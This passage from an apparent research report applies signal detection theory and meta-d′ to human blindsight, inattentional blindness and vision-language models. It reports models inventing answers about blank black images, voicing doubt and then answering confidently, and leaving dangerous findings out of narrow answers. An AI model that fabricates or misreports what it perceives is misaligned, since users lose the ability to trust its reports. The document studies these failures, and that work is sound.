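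Phillips argues that blindsight is weak, unusual conscious vision, which patients don't acknowledge because their criterion for saying they see something is so cautious. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that for some stimuli the patient GY's awareness is far more impaired than his ability to discriminate. They accept that he is aware of some things in his blind field, such as fast movement, and base their case on faint stimuli that are static or slow.

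Their best evidence is an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. GY reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field. Tiredness or a cautious personality would have affected both fields. GY was also as willing to bet money on his blind-field answers as on his sighted-field answers, so a general reluctance to commit himself is an unlikely explanation.

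Phillips responds that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell stop from go by the position of the light, and someone who can't recognise shapes can do it by colour. Similarly, in *visual masking*, a second image makes a briefly shown target hard to see. People sometimes detect the target only because the mask seems to expand or change in brightness, and then say they didn't see the target. GY may have a faint impression that is enough to guide his choices but that he doesn't count as seeing. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) supports a link between the impression and the choices, as it found that GY's ability to discriminate stimuli in his blind field correlated with his awareness of them.

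In another experiment, GY had to choose the location where a target had *not* appeared. With high-contrast targets in his blind field, he wrongly chose the target's location 62% of the time, almost as often as when it was the right answer (64%). The experimenters concluded that the information was unconscious, reasoning that GY could have acted against it if he had been aware of it. Phillips suggests that GY may instead have picked the location with the stronger signal, switching only when he clearly saw the target. If he rarely counted anything as seen, this rule would produce the same errors.

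Michel and Lau think that Phillips needs too many special assumptions to explain why GY's criterion is so much stricter on one side, and why it is unstable only for static stimuli. They propose two criteria. Sensory activity must pass a *perceptual criterion* before the person experiences anything, while a *response criterion* determines what the person says. People normally set the response criterion by the perceptual one, answering yes when they see something. If GY has no experience of static stimuli, he has nothing to set his response criterion by, so it drifts.

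Researchers can't tell these two criteria apart from the measured value of c. Michel and Lau cite evidence that perception itself can change c. For example, experimenters shifted the criterion of mice by altering the activity of V1 neurons on individual presentations. The alterations were too unpredictable for the mice to have adopted a new strategy. If researchers treat every change in c as a habit of answering, no comparison with matched sensitivity could reveal a difference in awareness. We find this a persuasive objection to treating GY's high c as proof that he sees. But it doesn't show that he fails to see, because Phillips's explanation fits the same numbers.

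Both sides agree that GY's brain has information about stimuli he denies seeing, which is the point that matters for this report. Internal evidence in a VLM is information in the same sense.

Some researchers have tried to get around the criterion by offering more than two answers. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested SL, a patient who had lost V1 in her left hemisphere. When SL had to label each answer "seen" or "guessed", she labelled only 11% "seen", and her guesses were above chance for four of five visual features, including colour (60%). On a scale from no experience to clear experience, she reported at least a glimpse of the same stimuli on 65% of trials, and was never reliably above chance when she reported no experience. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that SL had degraded conscious vision.

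The scale clearly changed what SL was willing to report, but the rest of the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Her accuracy on colour fell to about 50–51% whether or not she reported a glimpse, so she had lost the ability that awareness was supposed to explain. She could still discriminate only contrast, and she reported no experience on fewer than 1% of the contrast trials, too few to test her accuracy on them. The scale also didn't remove the criterion. For the other four features, c was between 0.23 and 0.99. By the usual formula, these values mean that SL was still cautious about reporting that she saw the stimulus, but the paper describes them as a bias towards reporting it.

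### Magnetic stimulation in healthy people

*Transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS) uses a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt a small area of the brain. Several groups had used it on the visual cortex of healthy volunteers and reported a temporary form of blindsight. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, ran three experiments of this kind, each with ten people, and measured d′ as well as the percentage of correct answers.

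In the first experiment, a faint grey bar, tilted left or right, appeared for 40 milliseconds on two thirds of the trials, and nothing appeared on the rest. The pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared. Participants said whether they had seen anything, and then chose left or right even if they had to guess. In some blocks the coil was over the visual cortex, and in others it was over the top of the head, where the pulse feels and sounds similar but doesn't disturb vision.

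The other two experiments asked whether participants had seen the bar's orientation, which is a more demanding question. In the third experiment, the bar was horizontal or vertical. Participants answered by shaping a hand as if to grasp it, because some researchers think unconscious vision mainly guides movement.

| Experiment | Correct after "no", pulse to visual cortex | Correct after "no", pulse to top of head | Forced-choice d′ minus yes/no d′, pulse to visual cortex |
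|---|---|---|---|
| 1: saw anything | 57% | 58% | −0.37 |
| 2: saw the orientation | 63% | 75% | −0.34 |
| 3: saw the orientation, answered by grasping | 61% | 68% | −0.20 |

The pulse to the visual cortex impaired vision. Average d′ was lower than for the control site in all three experiments (0.71 vs. 1.47, 1.32 vs. 2.39, and 1.24 vs. 1.87). When participants denied having seen the bar or its orientation, their accuracy was still above chance in the second and third experiments and narrowly missed significance in the first (p = 0.056), so judged by percent correct alone, this looks like blindsight.

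But d′ did not differ significantly between the two tasks in any experiment. Real blindsight should make people more sensitive in the forced choice, but the small differences Lloyd and colleagues found all go the other way. With ten people per experiment, they could have missed a modest effect. People also had to detect a bar in one task and judge its tilt in the other, so there is no strong reason to expect exactly equal values of d′.

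The control site provides better evidence. After a "no", participants did at least as well when the pulse spared their visual cortex as when it disrupted it, so the disruption can't have produced the pattern. A cautious criterion explains it easily, because people then deny seeing some bars that still give them usable evidence. These results cast doubt on the earlier TMS studies, but they don't settle the case of GY, whose sensitivity to static stimuli did differ between tasks.

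### Inattentional blindness

People with healthy brains also miss things in plain view when they are busy with something else. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, and many have concluded that these viewers don't see the gorilla at all. Their evidence is usually viewers' answers to a yes/no question about whether they noticed anything unusual.

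Nartker and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which reports five experiments with about 25,000 people (about 19,000 after exclusions). In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near one edge of the display. The experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on.

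Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of them located the line correctly (d′ = 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.85). In a second experiment, people who denied noticing a line could tell better than chance whether it had been red or blue (d′ = 0.38). A third, larger experiment found some sensitivity even among the 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing (d′ = 0.34), though not clearly among the 601 who were moderately confident (d′ = 0.05).

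Three of the experiments included *absent trials*, in which some participants saw nothing extra but answered the same questions. These give a false-alarm rate, which earlier studies lacked. In Experiment 5, participants counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box, and for some of them a coloured shape also crossed the box for five seconds. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. This gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, so the group was cautious about saying yes.

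With the same d′ but an unbiased criterion, we estimate that about 16% of people would have missed the shape instead of 29%, and false alarms would have risen from 7% to 16%. On this estimate, nearly half of the apparent blindness came from people's cautious criterion. They may still have good reasons to avoid reporting something they are unsure about.

The people who said no in Experiment 5 retained very little information. Their d′ was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, or roughly 52% and 55% correct for an unbiased observer, and they were not reliably above chance on location. With 2,339 people in the group, even effects this small are statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that inattention doesn't remove all information, but it doesn't show that most of these people saw the shape reasonably well.

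### The "super subject"

Inattentional blindness is hard to measure in one person because asking about the unexpected stimulus makes the person expect it on later trials. Each participant can therefore have only one critical trial, and one answer isn't enough to calculate d′. Nartker and colleagues combined all the participants' answers and analysed them as if they came from a single observer, whom they call a "super subject".

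The result is for the group as a whole and doesn't show how the evidence is spread among its members. In the first experiment, all 107 people who noticed nothing might have had the same weak evidence about the line's location, or 29 of them might have known exactly where it was while the other 78 guessed. If half of those guesses were correct, 68 people would have been right, which is again 63.6%. The people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing could also be such a mixture.

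An individual's answer doesn't settle the matter either. Someone may have chosen the right side by luck, or the wrong side because noise outweighed the evidence they had, they forgot what they saw, or they clicked the wrong button. The experiments also can't show whether the remaining information was conscious. Nartker and colleagues think it probably was, because people used it to make deliberate choices, but they call this conclusion tentative. A defender of unconscious vision could interpret these choices the way Michel and Lau interpret GY's.

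### Applying these methods to models

A VLM that describes a photograph without mentioning an odd object in it is similar to someone who misses the gorilla. To measure how well the model detects the object, researchers need matched images without it to serve as absent trials.

If a model denies that an object is present, a forced choice about the same object can show whether it has usable evidence. Both tasks should use the same images and ask about the same property, and researchers should compare them by d′ after dividing the forced-choice value by √2. If d′ is still higher in the forced choice, the yes/no answers are losing information, though the reason could be an unstable criterion, which could result from prompts whose wording varies between images. Neither a "no" nor failure in both tasks proves that perception failed, because the information may be in the hidden states without reaching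 either answer.

Unlike a person, a model can be tested with unexpected objects repeatedly without coming to expect them, because a researcher can start a new conversation for every image, leaving the model no memory of earlier questions. Researchers can therefore calculate d′ for a single model from thousands of critical trials. But pooling images creates the same ambiguity as pooling people. A model that is right 64% of the time after saying no may have weak evidence in every image, or clear evidence in about a quarter of them and none in the rest. With an open-weight model, researchers can start to separate these cases by examining the logits and hidden states for each image.

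## Confidence as a measure of access to one's own perception

Researchers can also use confidence ratings to study how much access observers have to their own evidence. The observer answers a question about an image, then rates how likely the answer is to be right. If right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones, the observer has some information about the quality of its own evidence. Psychologists call this kind of self-assessment *metacognition*.

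Stated confidence matters for misreports because it is part of the report. A VLM that calls a blue banana "yellow" warns the user of a possible error only if it also rates the answer as doubtful.

### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

Suppose Carla and Dev each look at 100 photographs, half of which show a chair, and say whether there is a chair in each one. Each is right 80 times. Carla says she is 80% sure of every answer. Dev says he is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 70% sure of the other 50, of which 35 are right.

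Carla and Dev are both perfectly *calibrated*, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But only Dev's ratings help someone decide which answers to check, because Carla's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses the term *metacognitive sensitivity* for how well an observer's confidence makes this separation.

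*Metacognitive bias* is the overall tendency to give high ratings. If Dev added nine points to every rating, he would become overconfident, but his sensitivity would stay the same because his ratings would still rank his answers in the same order. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the extreme example of an observer who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This observer has perfect sensitivity but is poorly calibrated.

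### From confidence ratings to meta-d′

Researchers measure metacognitive sensitivity by applying the concepts of hits and false alarms to confidence. The type 2 hit rate, H₂, is the share of right answers that get high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate, F₂, is the share of wrong answers that do. For Dev, H₂ is 45/80, or 56%, and F₂ is 5/20, or 25%.

When the rating scale has several levels, each level can serve as the cut-off for "high" confidence, and together these cut-offs produce a type 2 ROC curve. The area under the curve (type 2 AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for Carla and 0.66 for Dev.

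Type 2 d′, computed as z(H₂) − z(F₂) by analogy with d′, assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers both follow bell curves of equal width. This assumption can't hold if the original evidence follows such curves, because right answers come from the part of each curve on the correct side of the criterion, and wrong answers come from the remaining tail.

Suppose that an unbiased observer has high confidence whenever the evidence x is more than a distance k from the criterion. Then

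H₂ = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

F₂ = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2)

The first line divides the share of all answers that are both right and high-confidence by the share that are right. The second line does the same for wrong answers.

These rates depend heavily on d′. With k = 1, H₂ and F₂ are both 32% when d′ = 0, since an observer who is guessing can't tell which guesses are correct. They are 45% and 22% when d′ = 1, and 59% and 14% when d′ = 2. The observer rates confidence the same way each time, so the gap between H₂ and F₂ widens only because the evidence about the photographs is better.

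The rates also depend on c. If the observer with d′ = 2 moves c from 0 to 1, and the confidence thresholds move with it, H₂ and F₂ become 68% and 31%. Type 2 d′ changes when the observer only becomes more reluctant to express high confidence. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, it rises from 1.12 at k = 0.5 to 1.50 at k = 2.

*Meta-d′*, a measure developed by Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, uses this dependence. Given d′ and the relative criterion c/d′, signal detection theory predicts the type 2 ROC curve of an ideal observer, one whose confidence is based on all the evidence behind the answer. Meta-d′ is the d′ that this ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings.

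Dev is right 80% of the time. If he does equally well with and without a chair, his d′ is 2 × z(0.80) = 1.68. An ideal observer with that d′ who gave high confidence to 56% of right answers, as Dev did, would give it to about 18% of wrong ones, while Dev gave it to 25%. Lowering the ideal observer's d′ makes its confidence less informative, and it matches Dev's 25% at a d′ of 1.32, which is Dev's meta-d′. In real studies, software fits all the rating levels together and treats "yes" and "no" answers separately.

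### Interpreting the ratio

The ratio meta-d′/d′, called *metacognitive efficiency*, measures how much of the evidence behind the answers also informs the confidence ratings. Dev's ratio is 0.79. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence, and a value of 1 as ideal. The ratio can exceed 1 if new information arrives after the answer, for example when someone notices they pressed the wrong key. In a VLM, a ratio clearly above 1 would suggest that the confidence rating reflects evidence that wasn't used in the answer.

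A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out misreports. If the banana's colour never reaches the last position in the sequence, neither the answer nor the confidence can depend on it, so the ratio could be 1 even though a probe at the image positions would detect blue.

The measure also depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory, including equal variance, and on a task with two possible answers. Fleming and Lau add that difficulty should stay roughly constant, because otherwise an observer can score well just by giving low confidence ratings to blurry photographs. The ratio is unstable when d′ is small, and we can't tell from a low value whether the confidence thresholds shift or the evidence gains extra noise.

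Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large human datasets. To check that the measures respond to real losses in metacognitive ability, he altered a small share of the confidence ratings, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones, and all 17 measures fell. In one dataset, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

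The other results were less encouraging. Many of the measures depended strongly on how well people performed the task, but only weakly on response bias or metacognitive bias. Most had poor test–retest reliability, so a person's score on one occasion only weakly predicted their score on another. Small samples also made changes in the ratings harder to detect. Altering 2% of the ratings lowered the scores by only about a third of a standard deviation with 50 trials, compared with a full standard deviation with 400. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect, but according to Servajean and Servajean he considers the ratio a good default. Sample size is less of a concern with AI models, which can answer tens of thousands of questions.

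### A human benchmark

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, asked whether people can use visual information that they have no introspective access to. Each trial had two intervals with visual masks, one containing a faint striped patch tilted left or right and the other containing no patch. Participants judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on the judgement they felt more confident about. Choosing between two judgements avoids most of the problem of metacognitive bias, just as a forced choice avoids most of the problem of a yes-bias.

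Any judgement about the empty interval is a guess. If someone could judge the tilt of the patch above chance but bet on that judgement only half the time, using the information would feel no different from guessing. Peters and Lau would count this as performance without awareness.

All nine participants bet on the interval with the patch more often than chance as soon as they could judge the patch's tilt better than chance. When they judged 75% of tilts correctly, they placed about 69% of their bets on that interval. This shortfall need not reflect imperfect introspection, because a simulated ideal observer showed it too. A bet involves noise from two intervals, while a tilt judgement involves noise from one. The results were similar when participants knew that one interval was empty and received feedback on their bets.

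One objection is that people may only have detected which interval contained something. If so, they should have bet more often on stronger patches even when they judged the tilt wrongly, but their bets on wrong judgements stayed at about 50%. Another objection is that people may have bet on a hunch, without any visual experience. Peters and Lau treat a hunch that tracks accuracy as a form of awareness, which partly settles the question by definition. They also ran a control study in which they asked people which interval looked more visible, and got much the same results.

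Peters and Lau tested nine people with one kind of stimulus, so their result can't exclude a small gap between performance and awareness. They also acknowledge that psychologists dispute the link between metacognitive sensitivity and awareness. Their result is compatible with Lau's defence of GY's blindsight, since damage to V1 might produce a gap that masking does not.

The design would suit VLMs well. A researcher could show a model two noisy images, only one of which contains a faint pattern, ask which way the pattern tilts in each, and then ask which answer is more likely to be right.

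### Language models rating their own answers

Research on confidence in AI has mostly used text. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models and conflicting conclusions about whether the models have it.

Servajean and Servajean come closest to the methods used with people. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, whether a sentence comes from speech or writing, and whether a "the" has been deleted from a sentence. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 trials. The ratio meta-d′/d′ was between about 0.65 and 0.90 across all nine combinations of model and task, so the models' confidence reflected much, but not all, of the information behind their answers.

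The study also shows why researchers should correct for d′. Across the nine combinations, type 2 AUROC correlated strongly with d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9). DeepSeek had a higher type 2 AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, mainly because DeepSeek's task was easier, but Mistral had the higher ratio.

Results also depend on the rating scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but answered only 79% of those correctly.

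Dai and Wang report that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model, raising the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered GPT-5.2's ratio to 0.69, because the models didn't spread their ratings over the narrower range. However, the formula they print for meta-d′, z(H₂) − z(F₂), is the formula for type 2 d′. Type 2 d′ changes with how readily a model gives high confidence ratings, so some of the apparent benefit of the shorter scale could come from a change in how often ratings pass the cut-off. Their ratios also can't be compared with those of Servajean and Servajean. The preference for a few round numbers doesn't depend on the formula, and it limits how much a stated rating can convey.

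Researchers can avoid rating scales by using the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, did this for four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across 224,000 answers to factual questions. An earlier version of the paper reported meta-d′, but Cacioli dropped it because open-ended questions have no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. Applying the formula anyway makes meta-d′ and d′ both depend on the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 whatever the model does.

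Cacioli instead calculates what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known. On one set of trivia questions, this share ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the base version of Llama-3. By the same measure, Dev's two levels of confidence remove about 6% of the uncertainty, and Carla's 80% removes none. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies measures of this kind to people matching faces.

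Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper also found that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception. Much of this pattern came from scoring errors. The software missed 53% of one model's correct answers, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better scoring, the inverse relationship weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. If the scoring software marks right answers as wrong, a model that is rightly confident in them will look overconfident.

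*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) cites several studies, of both language models and VLMs, in which a model's word probabilities indicated errors that its stated confidence did not. It also raises a problem for both signals, which is that some questions are hard for every model, and a model can give low ratings to questions that look hard without monitoring its own evidence. A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model's confidence predicts the errors that it makes and other models don't.

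### Confidence in answers about images

Nobody appears to have published a meta-d′ for a VLM answering questions about images. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) recommends extending confidence tests to visual models, but tests only written cases. POPE would be a reasonable place to start, but researchers would need to group the questions by difficulty and check that the model uses more than one or two levels of the confidence scale.

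The closest available results are type 2 AUROCs. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the VLM Reliability Probe, a set of methods for finding signals that predict whether an answer is right. They used it to test three open-weight models on 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split.

| Signal (type 2 AUROC on POPE) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
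|---|---|---|---|
| How focused the model's attention is | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

In these models, focused attention on the right part of an image predicted correctness no better than chance, although people often treat it as a sign that the answer is reliable. Hiding the most attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8 points in LLaVA and 11 in PaliGemma, so the models need those regions, but the shape of their attention doesn't indicate whether they will interpret the regions correctly.

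The answer's probability did little better. Qwen2-VL got 87.4% of the POPE questions right, which implies a d′ of about 2.3 if it had no bias. By our calculation, an ideal observer with that d′ would have a type 2 AUROC of 0.83. The measured 0.53 corresponds to a meta-d′ of only about 0.2, which makes the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ less than 0.1. If we use agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence, the same conversion gives a ratio of about 0.85.

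The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the model answers with one word, that word's probability determines how often it should appear in ten samples, so agreement among the samples is a noisy estimate of that probability and shouldn't predict errors much better. The models may have written longer answers when sampled, or the probability may come from the wrong tokens, as in the faulty POPE readout that Jayakumar and Thilak identified. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the low figures only weakly support the claim that VLMs lack access to their own visual evidence.

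The probability of the answer also worked much better in some other tests. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compared it with the probe on VQAv2, which asks general questions about images, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in them. For PaliGemma, the probability scored 0.89 on VQAv2 and 0.86 on TextVQA, higher than the probe on both. For Qwen2-VL, it scored higher than the probe on VQAv2 (0.89 against 0.78) but lower on TextVQA. For LLaVA, it stayed near 0.56 on both.

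The probe's 0.97 for Qwen2-VL is above the ideal observer's 0.83, so the hidden states seem to contain information about correctness beyond the evidence used in the answer. For a yes/no question, knowing whether the answer is wrong is enough to correct it. We would expect the hidden states to contain this extra information if many of the errors were misreports. Mann and colleagues describe a case that fits this pattern. PaliGemma wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. The logit lens showed support for "yes" growing over the first ten layers before "no" overtook it.

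But the probe had an advantage over the model's own confidence, because it learned from hundreds of answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong. It could have learned that the model often errs about certain objects, without using any evidence from the particular image. The test set was also small, since a fifth of the 1,000 questions would contain only about 25 errors by Qwen2-VL.

### Questions that a video cannot answer

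A model should also recognise when an image or video doesn't contain the answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests 16 VLMs on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In some pairs, one video shows where a ball ends up, and in the other an opaque wall hides the outcome. In others, one video stops before an unpredictable process, such as tumbling dice, has finished. The remaining pairs keep the video and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

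The score multiplies a model's accuracy on the answerable version by the difference between how often it declines to answer when it should and how often it declines when it shouldn't. Models that always answer or always decline get zero. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. It declined to answer 49% of the unanswerable questions and 1.5% of the answerable ones. GPT-5 Mini declined to answer only 3% of the unanswerable questions.

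Declining is a yes/no decision about whether the evidence is sufficient, so we can calculate d′ and c from how often a model declines unanswerable and answerable questions. We can't calculate meta-d′, because the model doesn't rate its confidence in its right and wrong answers. When Pramono and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 86% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and wrongly declined 4.9% of answerable ones, up from 1.5%. Treating these averages as one observer's rates, we calculate that c fell from 1.35 to 0.29 and d′ rose from 1.6 to 2.7. Much of the original failure to decline therefore came from a very strict criterion.

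The same instruction had a different effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model. It raised the rate at which the model declined unanswerable questions from 28% to 39%, but also raised the rate for answerable ones from 1.1% to 8.9%. By the same calculation, the model's d′ fell from 1.7 to 1.1, so the instruction made it decline more often without making it better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

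Models were about four times as likely to detect a problem with the question as to detect missing visual evidence. Written reasoning didn't always help. Researchers examined traces from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL that ended in unjustified answers. In 24% of them, the model expressed doubt and then gave a confident answer anyway. On some questions, this version was less likely to decline to answer than the version without reasoning.

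Pramono and colleagues tested whether the models register the problem internally by training probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases. A probe could do well on one set of videos just by detecting a wall, so they trained each probe on one kind of problem and tested it on another. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The average stayed about the same when they kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered, along with their answerable counterparts.

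The researchers conclude that the models encode the lack of evidence but fail to express it. The results support this for some kinds of problem, but the highest figures are probably inflated, because they used the test results to pick the best of 37 layers for each test.

They also tried changing the model's behaviour by adding the average difference between unanswerable and answerable cases to the hidden states at one layer. With the instruction about saying "I don't know", this raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B declined answerable questions from 11% to 54%, and subtracting the difference lowered the rate for unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. With the ordinary prompt, the addition raised the rate for answerable questions only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the ordinary prompt keeps the signal from affecting the answer. That may explain the Qwen result, but it doesn't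 explain the LLaVA-Video result, where the addition raised the rate from 13% to 50% even with the ordinary prompt.

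## Behavioural tests that change the task or the image

If a model's answers change when a researcher alters one thing about the task or the image, the answers depend on that thing. The earlier comparison of yes/no questions with forced choices changed the form of the question. Other experiments give the model a competing task, or blank out, blur or remove the image. Most need only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models.

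### Counting ribs

Many people who are counting basketball passes in a video fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave VLMs a similar task. Shin pasted a yellow star or a translucent disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, making 48 test images. Shin used two instructions, one to count the pairs of ribs carefully and the other to describe everything the model saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the object.

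| Model | Mentions the star while counting ribs | Mentions the star in an open description | Open descriptions that mention an object when there is none | d′ for open descriptions (star and disc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 36% | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% | 9% | 1.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 0% | 2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 18% | 2.09 |

The results for the disc were similar. Neither OpenAI model mentioned it while counting, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 70% of the time. The false-alarm rates in the table come from only 11 images without an object. GPT-4o's 36% is four images, so the differences in d′ between models mean little.

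A later audit found that the 12 images included two pairs of duplicates, a labelled drawing and a photograph of old X-ray equipment. When Shin kept only the eight distinct radiographs, GPT-4o still mentioned the star in 94% of open descriptions and never mentioned it while counting.

The open descriptions show that GPT-4o can detect and name an object of this size, so its vision encoder can't be dropping the star every time. But the model may still process the star less when it is counting ribs. If the image tokens come before the instruction, the hidden states at the image positions are the same in both conditions, but the instruction can change what later positions collect from them. The rate would be 0% if the model collected information about the ribs and nothing about the star, or if it collected both but left the star out of its answer because nobody asked about it.

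We can't use d′ to choose between these explanations, because the OpenAI models had no hits and no false alarms while counting. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed anything odd wouldn't distinguish them either. The image tokens would still be in the conversation, so the model could attend to them again, whereas a person who missed the gorilla can't watch the film again.

Shin thinks that a narrow request mainly limits what the model chooses to mention, and supports this with text-only radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. Four models always reported the second finding when asked for an open analysis, but almost never did when asked one narrow question about the nodule. The narrow question also shortened the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the average rose to 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned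 the second finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out. A narrow request can therefore cause omissions without any failure of vision, so this is also a plausible explanation for the star.

One objection is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that the people counting passes were too. But many of those people deny having noticed anything even when asked, whereas the models left the information out and nobody asked them about it. We don't think such an omission is a misreport, because a rib count doesn't contradict the presence of a star. Omissions can still be dangerous in a hospital, and models differ in how often they mention findings they weren't asked about. In the written cases, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second finding 96% of the time even when the prompt forbade it, while GPT-5 never reported it under a narrow instruction.

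### Blank images

An image can change a model's output probabilities without changing the words it chooses. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) used these probabilities to test nine open-weight VLMs on 1,000 questions each. The questions covered object presence, object position, counting, and reasoning that needs outside knowledge. Each model answered every question once with the right photograph and once with a black rectangle of the same size.

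The test begins by asking whether the model registers that the image is blank. Hong and Quan took a few sentences such as "The image is completely black" and measured how much more probable each became when the photograph was replaced by the rectangle. If S(a | image) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to sentence a, the score is

LAD = the largest value, over all sentences a, of S(a | blank) − S(a | photo)

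LAD stands for latent anomaly detection. A score above 1.5 counts as registering the blank and means that the typical probability of each token in the sentence rises by a factor of more than e^1.5, or about 4.5.

Next, the test measures how far the model's predictions depend on the photograph. At each position in the answer, Hong and Quan compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens w in the two conditions, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

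D = Σ P(w | photo) × log[P(w | photo) / P(w | blank)]

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model gives "blue" 80% and "yellow" 20% when shown a photograph of a blue banana, but 10% and 90% when shown the black rectangle. Then D = 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Hong and Quan average D over the 30% of positions where it is largest. If the average is 1.0 or less, they conclude that the model is ignoring the image.

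Finally, for cases that pass both thresholds, a language model judges whether the tested model invented an answer about the black rectangle or refused, for example by pointing out that the image is black.

| Share of cases (%) | Doesn't register the blank | Ignores the image | Refuses | Fabricates an answer | "Fabricates" in earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1 | 27.5 | 46.9 | 25.5 | 72.4 |
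| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 4.7 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 3.9 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 0.9 | 98.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 5.3 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 71.8 | 79.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8 | 25.2 | 0.1 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| All nine models | 5.6 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 28.1 | 75.9 |

In 28.1% of all 9,000 cases, the models registered the blank image but still invented an answer. Hong and Quan call this "visual sycophancy", although no user put pressure on the models. The models also invented answers in many of the cases in the first two columns, so about 47% of all blank images received an invented answer.

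For the 28.1%, the test rules out a failure to register the blank image. The answers usually don't show that the model registered it. Two people read a sample of responses and agreed that 25 were fabrications, and they found no sign of the blank image in 20 of those. These answers are misreports in a limited sense, because information that the image is black contradicts an answer such as "two dogs".

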